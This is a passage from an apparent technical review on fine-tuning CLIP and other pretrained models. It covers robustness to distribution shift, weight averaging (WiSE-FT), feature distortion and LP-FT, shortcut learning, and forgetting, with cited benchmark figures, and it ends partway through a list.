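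Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues found the same pattern with the largest CLIP model in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). Fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% and lowered its average across the five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. They also fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tested it on two later reproductions of that dataset. As with V2, fine-tuning raised accuracy, from 92.5% to 95.9% on one and from 88.8% to 91.3% on the other.

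The size of the loss depends on how the model is fine-tuned. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the frozen ViT-B/16 encoder, it reached 79.9% on ImageNet and averaged 57.2% on the shifted sets, about one point below zero-shot. Training the whole network also changes the features that the classifier relies on. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points, but their ImageNet accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other, so a team validating on ImageNet would barely notice a difference.

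Published results for a two-stage recipe, which trains the output layer first and then the whole network, show how much such details can matter. For this recipe on ViT-B/16, Kim and colleagues list an average accuracy of 60.3% on the shifted test sets, which is higher than zero-shot CLIP's. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, list 55.5% for the same recipe and model, which is lower than zero-shot CLIP's. The ImageNet accuracies are almost identical, at 81.7% and 81.5%.

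### Effective robustness

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on the shifted sets too, so a high score on sketches may mean only that a model is a good classifier in general. In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed correcting for this with effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score.

To calculate it, researchers first take many models trained on ImageNet alone and fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on a shifted set from accuracy on ImageNet. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, describe the usual form, a straight line after both accuracies have gone through the logit function, ln(a/(1 − a)). The effective robustness of a model f is then

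ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)).

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that a model trained on ImageNet with 68.3% ImageNet accuracy would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 has the same ImageNet accuracy but gets 48.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, so its effective robustness there is about 34 points.

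A model can gain accuracy under shift while losing effective robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. In the table above, fine-tuning widens CLIP's gap between ImageNet and V2 from 6.4 points to 10.3, which is closer to the drop of an ordinary ImageNet model, but it also raises accuracy on V2 by 8.5 points.

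Effective robustness helps explain why a model copes with shift, but a team choosing a model needs the one with the highest accuracy on its test data. The two measures can rank models differently. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, zero-shot CLIP had an effective robustness of 30.3 points across the five sets. A model made by averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights had 22.2, but its accuracy on those sets was 5.6 points higher.

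### A few labels per class

Few teams have the roughly 1,300 images per class that ImageNet provides. Singh and colleagues cut the training set to 1, 5 or about 13 images per class (roughly 1,000, 5,000 or 13,000 in total) and fitted a new classifier to the frozen features of CLIP ViT-B/16. Averaged over the three sizes, the classifier scored 50.8% on ImageNet and 27.5% on the shifted sets. Zero-shot CLIP scored 67.9% and 57.4%, about 17 and 30 points higher. Singh and colleagues concluded that it seemed better not to use so few labels on ImageNet. They found the opposite on wildlife photographs and tissue slides, where zero-shot CLIP did badly.

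The original CLIP paper compared the in-distribution accuracy of zero-shot CLIP and few-shot linear classifiers across 20 datasets. On average, zero-shot CLIP matched a classifier fitted to CLIP's own features with four labelled examples per class, and roughly matched the best 16-example classifier fitted to any other public model's features. According to the paper, this is because a caption names the intended concept, whereas a classifier given a single photograph must infer which of the many things in it the label refers to.

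OpenAI's team also tried to combine the text-derived weights with a few labelled examples. They trained a classifier on the examples and penalised it for moving away from those weights, the same kind of regularisation towards w₀ that helped in the linear example. The best penalty they found was often so strong that the result was simply the zero-shot classifier. With so few examples, the labels added little detectable benefit.

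The classifiers in these comparisons mostly learned new weights instead of using the text-derived ones. Methods that keep the text encoder's contribution do much better. Kim and colleagues compared several such methods using 16 images per class and four of the shifted sets, leaving out ObjectNet. Zero-shot ViT-B/16 averages 59.5% on those four. CoOp, which keeps CLIP frozen and learns numerical vectors to replace the words around each class name, scored 71.5% on ImageNet and 59.3% on the shifted sets. Their own method scored 73.9% and 62.4%. A small labelled set can therefore improve CLIP in-distribution without making it worse under shift, if the method builds on the zero-shot classifier.

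### Averaging the weights

WiSE-FT, short for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning", is a simple way to build on it. Wortsman and colleagues start with the zero-shot weights θ₀, including the output layer built from the captions. They then proceed in two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the labelled set in the ordinary way, which gives weights θ₁.
2. Choose a number α between 0 and 1 and average the two sets of weights, one weight at a time: θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

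The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run than either parent. Trying another value of α requires no further training. Wortsman and colleagues obtained these accuracies with ViT-B/16:

| α | ImageNet (%) | Average of the five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
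| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 53.8 |

An equal mix beats both original models on ImageNet and on the shifted test sets. Under shift, it scores 4.9 points higher than the zero-shot model and 9.2 points higher than the fine-tuned one. On ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning reduced accuracy the most, the equal mix scores 52.2%, against 49.8% for the zero-shot model in the same experiment. With the largest CLIP model, the equal mix reaches 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% under shift.

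If only the output layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. That helps when the models make different mistakes, as in the linear example, and Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned linear classifier did. Each also tended to be more confident where it was more accurate. When the two disagreed, the averaged model's prediction usually matched the zero-shot model's on shifted images, except on V2, and the fine-tuned model's on ImageNet.

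The success of averaging is harder to explain when fine-tuning has changed every layer. If two networks start from different random weights, averaging their trained weights usually gives a network no better than a random classifier. But fine-tuning starts from θ₀, and Wortsman and colleagues found in experiments that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line from θ₀ to θ₁. They left the theoretical explanation open.

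Wortsman and colleagues also tried gentler fine-tuning, with lower learning rates, shorter training or a penalty on distance from θ₀, but none of these matched the best combinations of ImageNet and shifted accuracy that averaging achieved. Only other forms of weight averaging, such as a running average during training, came close. Kim and colleagues' method, R-Adapter, adds small trainable layers to CLIP and includes a form of weight averaging. It reached 82.0% on ImageNet and 64.8% under shift with ViT-B/16 while training 20.5 million weights. Training fewer weights was not enough by itself to keep accuracy under shift above zero-shot CLIP's, since on the smaller ViT-B/32, R-Adapter without the averaging and its other safeguards scored 47.7%, compared with 48.7% for zero-shot CLIP.

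### Choosing the mix

In the table, shifted accuracy peaks at an α of about 0.4 and ImageNet accuracy at about 0.7, so no single α is best for both. A team that chose α by validating on ImageNet would pick about 0.7 and lose 2.9 points under shift. The linear example had the same problem. Wortsman and colleagues recommend an α of 0.5 when nothing is known about the test data. On ViT-B/16, accuracy at that α is 0.5 points below the best under shift and 0.9 points below the best on ImageNet.

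Zhu and colleagues also found that the best mix for ImageNet was not the best for the shifted sets. In their experiments the two optimal values of α were 0.5 and 0.3, and choosing either one cost between 1.6 and 3.6 points on the other measure. They proposed to use a different mix for each image, in a method called variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF):

1. Find every training image that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model gets wrong. Store the fine-tuned model's features for these images as the "zero-shot failure set".
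2. For each new image x, measure the distance d(x) from its features to the k-th nearest member of that set.
3. Average the two models' predicted probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model the weight ω(x) = 1/(1 + exp((d(x) − a)/b)) and the zero-shot model the rest.

The constants a and b come from validation on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues use a = 1.5 and b = 0.6 as an illustration. With these values, the fine-tuned model gets a weight of 0.84 for an image at distance 0.5 from the failure set and 0.30 for one at distance 2, the largest possible. The method relies on the observation that the closer an image was to the failure set, the better the fine-tuned model did relative to the zero-shot one.

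Zhu and colleagues justify the weighting with a variance argument. If both models are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the fine-tuned model is V_zs/(V_zs + V_ft), where V_zs and V_ft are the variances of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' errors on that image. The best blend in the linear example, b²/(b² + v), has the same form. VRF in effect estimates this ratio separately for each image.

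With ViT-B/16, VRF scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% under shift. Averaging the two models' outputs with a fixed weight gave 82.2% and 60.2%, and averaging their weights gave 82.5% and 60.6%. VRF's advantage looks smaller next to the results of Wortsman and colleagues, who used a fine-tuned model of almost identical accuracy. Their plain weight average scored 82.4% and 61.9% with α = 0.6, and 81.7% and 63.0% with the default of 0.5. VRF therefore improves on a mix tuned to ImageNet, but on this model it does no better than a well-chosen fixed mix. It also has to run two networks and search the failure set for every image.

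### Larger pretraining sets

A broader pretraining set usually makes the zero-shot model better, but it does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024, revised February 2025), Hwang, Cheung and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by fine-tuning on shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tuned a model on one of eight versions, including the five above, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each version. Most of these sets are much smaller than ImageNet, so the experiment is closer to what a team with limited data faces.

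Hwang and colleagues compared image models with different pretraining, including OpenAI's CLIP and a later CLIP-style model pretrained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Before fine-tuning on small datasets, the LAION-2B model was the most accurate on four of the eight test sets, which contain sketches, cartoons and other renditions, and OpenAI's CLIP was the most accurate on three others. After fine-tuning, the models with the richest pretraining were the least robust. A linear probe worked best for the LAION-2B model among the methods tested.

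The experiment provides limited evidence about zero-shot CLIP because every model in the main comparison started out already fine-tuned on ImageNet. Hwang and colleagues also used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for every model. Small changes in those settings can move accuracy on the shifted test sets by several points, so gentler fine-tuning might have changed the ranking. The result is still a reason not to assume that a stronger broad model will be safer to fine-tune.

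### Did CLIP already know the shifted images?

Sketches and cartoons differ from most ImageNet images but are common on the web. Zero-shot CLIP may do well on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch because it was pretrained on many similar images. If so, its accuracy on these test sets is little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar images.

Fang and colleagues showed that CLIP's robustness advantage comes from its pretraining data, not from learning through language. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained one model CLIP-style on the images and text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The CLIP-style model was about as robust as standard ImageNet models of the same accuracy. In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on 15 million captioned Flickr images without any language model, using the captions only to search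 for class names. It performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same images. Effective robustness depended heavily on the training images and little on the training method.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the training data mattered because it contained near-copies of the test images. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of the sketches least similar to anything in LAION-400M.

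Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet. They removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model retrained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The retrained model's ImageNet-Sketch score is still far above the 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

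The pruning left many other drawings in the data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, it removed close matches but kept sketches of cats and chairs. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection consisted of renditions. To try to remove renditions altogether, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and used them to extract 57 million images that were almost all photographs.

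A CLIP model trained from scratch on photographs averaged 22.0% accuracy on seven test sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, while one trained from scratch on 57 million random LAION images averaged 40.7%. On photographic test sets the two models were about equal, at 36.9% and 37.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs in the training set with renditions raised accuracy on the rendition test sets to 40.5%, so most of CLIP's advantage on renditions came from training on renditions.

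Training on one style of image still helps somewhat with others. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP models pretrained on several styles did better on a style left out of training than models pretrained almost entirely on photographs.

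If a team's test images are common on the web, their overlap with CLIP's training data is a reason to use CLIP zero-shot. The overlap also means that the ImageNet results aren't evidence that zero-shot CLIP will withstand all shifts, particularly shifts to images that were rare in its training data.

Removing renditions from pretraining leaves CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet intact. Effective robustness here is an advantage over models trained only on ImageNet, so this result does not settle whether zero-shot CLIP beats fine-tuned CLIP. In Kim and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning lowers average accuracy on those three photographic sets from 55.3% to 51.6%. Most of this loss comes from ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because an ImageNet-trained network got them wrong. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet may make some of the same errors. On the other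 two sets, fine-tuning raises the average from 58.0% to 59.8%, because accuracy rises more on V2 than it falls on ObjectNet. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the CLIP model trained only on photographs and see whether it still lost accuracy on sketches and cartoons.

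## How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

Sampling error explains little of the accuracy CLIP lost on drawings and unusual photographs after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation, feature distortion, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like those in the labelled set more than the features of other inputs. The output layer, or head, adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the features that changed less.

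### Fine-tuning against linear probing on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe, which cannot distort the features because it freezes them. They used six labelled sets, each with 20,000 to more than a million examples, and ten shifted test sets. For half of the test sets, the pretrained model was trained on images without text, so it had no zero-shot classifier to compare with. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data.

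| Labelled set and shifted test set | Fine-tuned (%) | Linear probe (%) | Probe's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10.1 (a close reproduction) | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, then STL (another image collection) | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of 30 classes) | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of 17 animal classes) | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| DomainNet (sketches, then photographs, paintings and clip art) | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
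| FMoW (satellite images of North America, then Africa and Europe) | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| ImageNet, then ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet, then ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet, then ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| ImageNet, then ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| Average | 59.3 | 66.2 | +6.9 |

In-distribution accuracy averaged 85.1% for fine-tuning and 82.9% for the probe. The probe won only on DomainNet, perhaps because that training set is fairly small. Under shift, fine-tuning won only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two test sets closest to the originals. The probe's average lead of 6.9 points under shift comes mostly from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Over the other seven test sets, its lead averages only about 1 point.

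Overfitting late in training does not explain the gap. When Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted data, fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe. Fine-tuning did overtake the probe on the satellite images.

Whether fine-tuning does worse than probing under shift also depends on the quality of the pretrained features. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues tried an older pretrained model that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning it gave 71% accuracy under shift and probing it gave 66%, whereas probing did better than fine-tuning with the better model.

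### A worked example

A model with two inputs can show how fine-tuning damages pretrained features. It predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the feature weights and v is the head. The true value is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the correct head is v = 1. Every example in the labelled set has x₂ = 0.

On those examples the prediction is vb₁x₁, and any pair with vb₁ = 1 fits them perfectly. The weight b₂ is always multiplied by zero, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, v changes at a rate proportional to b₁, and b₁ changes at a rate proportional to v, with the same factor at each moment, so v² − b₁² stays constant throughout training.

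A new head usually starts at zero or at random values. If v starts at 0, the constant is −1. Training ends where vb₁ = 1 and v² − b₁² = −1, which gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. The model is then right on every training example, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts vb₂ = 0.786, and the true value is 1. If v starts at 3, the constant is 8 and training ends at v = 2.85 and b₁ = 0.35, so the prediction for the same input is 2.85. A linear probe keeps b₁ = 1, learns v = 1 and is right on both kinds of input.

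Early stopping does not help here, because the prediction for the unfamiliar input equals v, and v never reaches 1 in either case. It rises from 0 to 0.786 in one and falls from 3 to 2.85 in the other.

The probe's advantage depends on good pretrained features. If pretraining had set b₂ to 1.272, fine-tuning from v = 0 would happen to predict the unfamiliar input correctly, while the probe would predict 1.272.

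### The theorem and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for a two-layer linear network, f(x) = vᵀBx, which turns d inputs into k features. The training examples span a space S of m dimensions, with m smaller than d − k, and the shifted data also vary in directions outside S. At every moment of fine-tuning, the error on the shifted data satisfies

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖)/(1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

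- σ_min measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.
- c is the cosine of the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions that the training examples leave out.
- w is the true weight vector.
- φ measures how far the initial head is from the correct one. It is the square root of |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|, where v₀ is the initial head and v\* the correct one.
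- ε bounds the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. The features stay fixed outside S, so the head would have to reach v\* to predict well there. But the head and the features change together, so moving the head a long way to v\* also changes the features inside S and causes errors there.

The theorem assumes squared error and gradient flow, and the comparison with the probe also assumes the labels follow a linear rule without noise. If the features are poor, ε is large, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the bound gives no information. As ε shrinks to zero, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's.

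Real networks follow the theory only loosely. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but in the linear theory the features of inputs entirely outside S would not move at all. On the satellite images, the features of shifted images moved further than those of in-distribution images, contrary to the prediction.

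### Probing first and fine-tuning second

The bound is zero when φ = 0, that is, when the head starts at the right value. LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) approximates this by starting fine-tuning from the probe's head. In the example above, linear probing gives v = 1, so the training error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

The test is more useful when the pretrained features are imperfect. This version has a third input, a true value of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and pretrained weights of 1.1, 0.9 and 1. In the labelled set, x₁ and x₂ vary independently and equally, but x₃ is always 0. The quantity that stays constant is now v² − b₁² − b₂². The table shows the resulting predictions when one input is 1 and the others are 0, so the correct answer is always 1.

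| Method | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 1 | x₃ = 1 (absent from training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.089 | 0.891 | 0.990 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.853 |
| LP-FT | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |

The probe cannot correct the errors in the features, and ordinary fine-tuning corrects them but does worse on the third input. LP-FT needs only a small change to the features, so it does well on all three inputs.

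In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy in-distribution and 68.9% under shift. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 and 9.6 points, and the probe by about 2.8 and 2.7 points. It also moved the features of Living-17 images about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. But on satellite images from North America it scored 51.8%, against 56.5% for fine-tuning, and with CLIP as the pretrained model on Living-17 it was 1.5 points behind the probe under shift.

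The theoretical case for LP-FT is weaker than the case against ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT has no error under shift if the pretrained features are perfect, but linear probing alone also has no error in that case. They could not prove an upper bound on the error for imperfect features.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a nonlinear network that has learned all but one of the features it needs. The best head for the pretrained features gives them incorrect weights to compensate for the missing one. LP-FT starts from that head and, in their setting, does not reach zero test error. Boursier and Flammarion instead update the head much faster than the features, so it is always the best head for the current features. In the limit they study, this keeps the old features and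 learns the new one from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, however many features the network already has. Their test data come from the same distribution as the labelled set, so the result concerns learning from few labels, not robustness to distribution shift.

Some later experiments support LP-FT. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) covers a setting in which several sites train a model together without pooling their data, and each site then fine-tunes its own copy. LP-FT consistently beat the other methods tested, and accuracy on the other sites' data fell more when the features changed more.

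### Contrary evidence from CLIP

In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) tested the feature distortion theory on three sizes of CLIP. They fine-tuned the models on DomainNet photographs and tested them on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. They also fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on four of its shifted versions. On ImageNet, fine-tuning changed the features of shifted images about as much as those of images like the training data. On DomainNet, it changed the features of shifted images more, whereas the theory predicts that it would change them less.

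The accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16 conflict with the theory as well.

| Method | DomainNet photographs (%) | Shifted DomainNet, average (%) | ImageNet (%) | Shifted ImageNet, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 86.0 | 47.5 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| LP-FT | 86.7 | 46.0 | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuning, head starting at zero | 87.7 | 53.0 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
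| Fine-tuning, head from the text encoder | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| Lipsum-FT | 89.0 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 62.7 |

LP-FT moved the features less, as intended, but had the lowest average accuracy under shift for all three model sizes on both datasets. The linear probe's result is even harder to explain by feature distortion. On shifted DomainNet images, the probe scored 10.8 points below zero-shot CLIP, although both use the same features, so the whole loss must come from the head. Photographs evidently provide too little information about how to weight CLIP's features for paintings and sketches. Zero-shot CLIP's head comes from the text encoder and does not depend on those photographs.

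The two studies also disagree about whether a probe or a fine-tuned model is more accurate under distribution shift. With the same CLIP model and the same four shifted versions of ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues' probe averaged 58% and their fine-tuned model 48%. Nam and colleagues got 54% for the probe and 56% for fine-tuning with a head that started at zero. Nam and colleagues used a different training recipe, and their fine-tuned model was also 1.4 points more accurate on ImageNet itself. Part of the damage Kumar and colleagues measured on ImageNet may therefore be avoidable with better training settings.

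Nam and colleagues propose a different cause, namely that fine-tuning weakens the match between CLIP's image features and its text features. Their method, Lipsum-FT, generates random strings of text and penalises any change in how closely each training image matches them:

R(θ) = (1/2M) Σₘ (⟨tₘ, g_θ(x)⟩ − ⟨tₘ, g₀(x)⟩)².

Here t₁ to t_M are the text vectors, g₀ is the original image encoder and g_θ is the fine-tuned one. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning and zero-shot CLIP on the table's averages under distribution shift. It requires a model with a text encoder, but no images from the shifted distributions.

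### Which layers to change

Protecting the pretrained features, as linear probing and LP-FT both do, is a mistake if the shift has broken those features. In the two-input example, start with a correct model, v = b₁ = b₂ = 1, and suppose a new sensor records x₁ at half its former strength, so the correct prediction becomes 2x₁ + x₂. The labelled set comes from the new sensor but still has x₂ = 0. Tuning only b₁ sets it to 2 and makes the model correct for all inputs. Tuning only the head sets v to 2, which also doubles the model's weight on x₂, although that weight was already correct. Tuning both gives v = b₁ = 1.41, so the weight on x₂ becomes 1.41 instead of 1.

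Now suppose the sensor is unchanged but the labels use a new unit that doubles every value. Tuning only the head gives correct predictions everywhere, but tuning only b₁ leaves the prediction for x₂ at half its correct value.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took image networks trained on a large source dataset and tuned one block of layers at a time on a small labelled set from the target distribution. Tuning the first block worked best for blurred or otherwise corrupted images, a middle block for new subtypes of the same classes, and the last layer when the relationship between features and labels had changed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, tuning the first block beat tuning the whole network by almost 3 points. Tuning the first block still helped with only one labelled image per class, and its advantage over tuning the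 whole network shrank as the number of labels grew.

After training CLIP ViT-B/16 on the source data, Lee and colleagues also tested it on two natural shifts: tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), where lighting and staining differ, and satellite images from new regions and years (FMoW).

| Layers tuned | Tissue slides (%) | Satellite images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
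| Embedding layer (the first) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

The best choice of layers to tune for one dataset was close to the worst for the other. The gaps were smaller with a different optimiser, and some results varied by several points between runs. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing layers automatically based on the size of their gradients. This beat tuning every layer but did not beat the best manual choice.

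These labels came from the target distribution, so validating on a held-out part of them could show which layers to tune. If the labelled set comes from a different distribution, validating on it can select the wrong layers, just as it can select the wrong model.

### Shortcuts in the labelled set

Fine-tuning can also fail under shift because the model learns a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the fine-tuning data but not elsewhere. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), gradient updates cannot distinguish the causes of the label from cues that merely occur with it in that data. Unlike distortion, this can happen with any starting head. It can also happen when the features are frozen, because a probe can use any cue the pretrained features already contain.

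*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) compared adaptation methods on artificial images in which a simple cue and a complex one both predicted the label. At test time, the simple cue became random. Full fine-tuning was especially prone to relying on the simple cue. When that cue had agreed with the label in 99% or 100% of training examples, a linear probe, which keeps the features fixed, relied on it least. When the correlation was weaker, training a good probe and then changing the features moderately worked better than keeping them fixed.

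Some shortcuts are already present in the pretrained model. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that one component of an ImageNet-pretrained network focused on the written annotations in the corners of chest X-rays in 123 images, or 61.5% of those tested. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, the share was 62.5%, including 121 of the original 123 images. If a hospital annotates its images consistently, the annotations help predict the label, so training does not penalize the network for using them, and validation at the same hospital would not reveal the problem.

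Language models have the same problem, but its severity varies. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. They used ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that learn from preferences. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task.

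Some shortcuts may be removable after training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, decomposed the difference into components ordered by size, and kept only the largest. On a dataset of online comments, this cut the accuracy gap between groups with and without the shortcut by up to a factor of five, while lowering overall accuracy by less than 2 points. Training with LoRA, which limits the update to the same rank from the start, did not have this effect. Sun and Troitskii call the evidence preliminary.

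### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the labelled set does not exercise. Researchers usually measure it on unrelated tasks, but forgetting could also make an image model worse at sketches after training on photographs. Researchers have recently studied whether the training method determines how much a language model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones.

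Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, RL preserved the old abilities much better. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

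E_x[KL(π₀‖π)] = E_x[Σ_y π₀(y | x) log(π₀(y | x)/π(y | x))],

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer y. This quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image experiment.

In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to identify whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any digit of the right parity as a correct answer, and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothes. Supervised training caused more forgetting than RL when it used arbitrary correct answers, but less when it used the correct answers closest to the original model's own. Forgetting therefore depended on which correct answers the model learned. RL tends to find answers close to the original model's because it starts from answers the model already gives. There is less choice of answers when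 a task accepts only one label per input.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with RL across several tasks and model families, and traced the advantage to training on the model's own answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning learned a science task faster than RL but disrupted more of the original model's internal circuits. It also found that KL divergence did not fully predict the forgetting.

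Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that supervised fine-tuning need not cause so much forgetting. Of two supervised runs on a tool-use task, the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the task (equivalent to one of its 97 test questions) and 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. In another experiment, where earlier work had reported severe forgetting, supervised fine-tuning with different hyperparameters matched RL on the new task with essentially no loss of earlier abilities. Choosing hyperparameters only by accuracy on the new task had hidden these options.

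This weakens the case that RL is necessary but does not fully settle the comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried dozens of settings for each method, and most of Joshi and colleagues' comparisons were not with RL but with self-distillation, which also trains on the model's own answers. For a team with a labelled set, the more useful result is that models with similar validation scores can differ greatly in what they have lost, as with CLIP models fine-tuned at different learning rates.

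Much of what fine-tuning changes may also be unnecessary. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by learning one constant vector per layer and adding it to the model's internal state for every input. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as with LoRA and higher than the 71.8% from full fine-tuning. The constant part of LoRA's update did less well on arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, that the model could learn only from the new data. Their main comparison did not involve distribution shift, so it does not show that the smaller change is more robust.

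### Telling the causes apart

A drop in accuracy under shift looks the same whatever caused it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separated two of the causes by training image networks on clean data and on skewed data, in which a watermark, a background or a person's gender predicted the label. They then recombined parts of the networks:

1. Keep the features learned from skewed data and retrain the head on clean data. Any error above that of the fully clean network shows that the features have lost useful information, which is forgetting.
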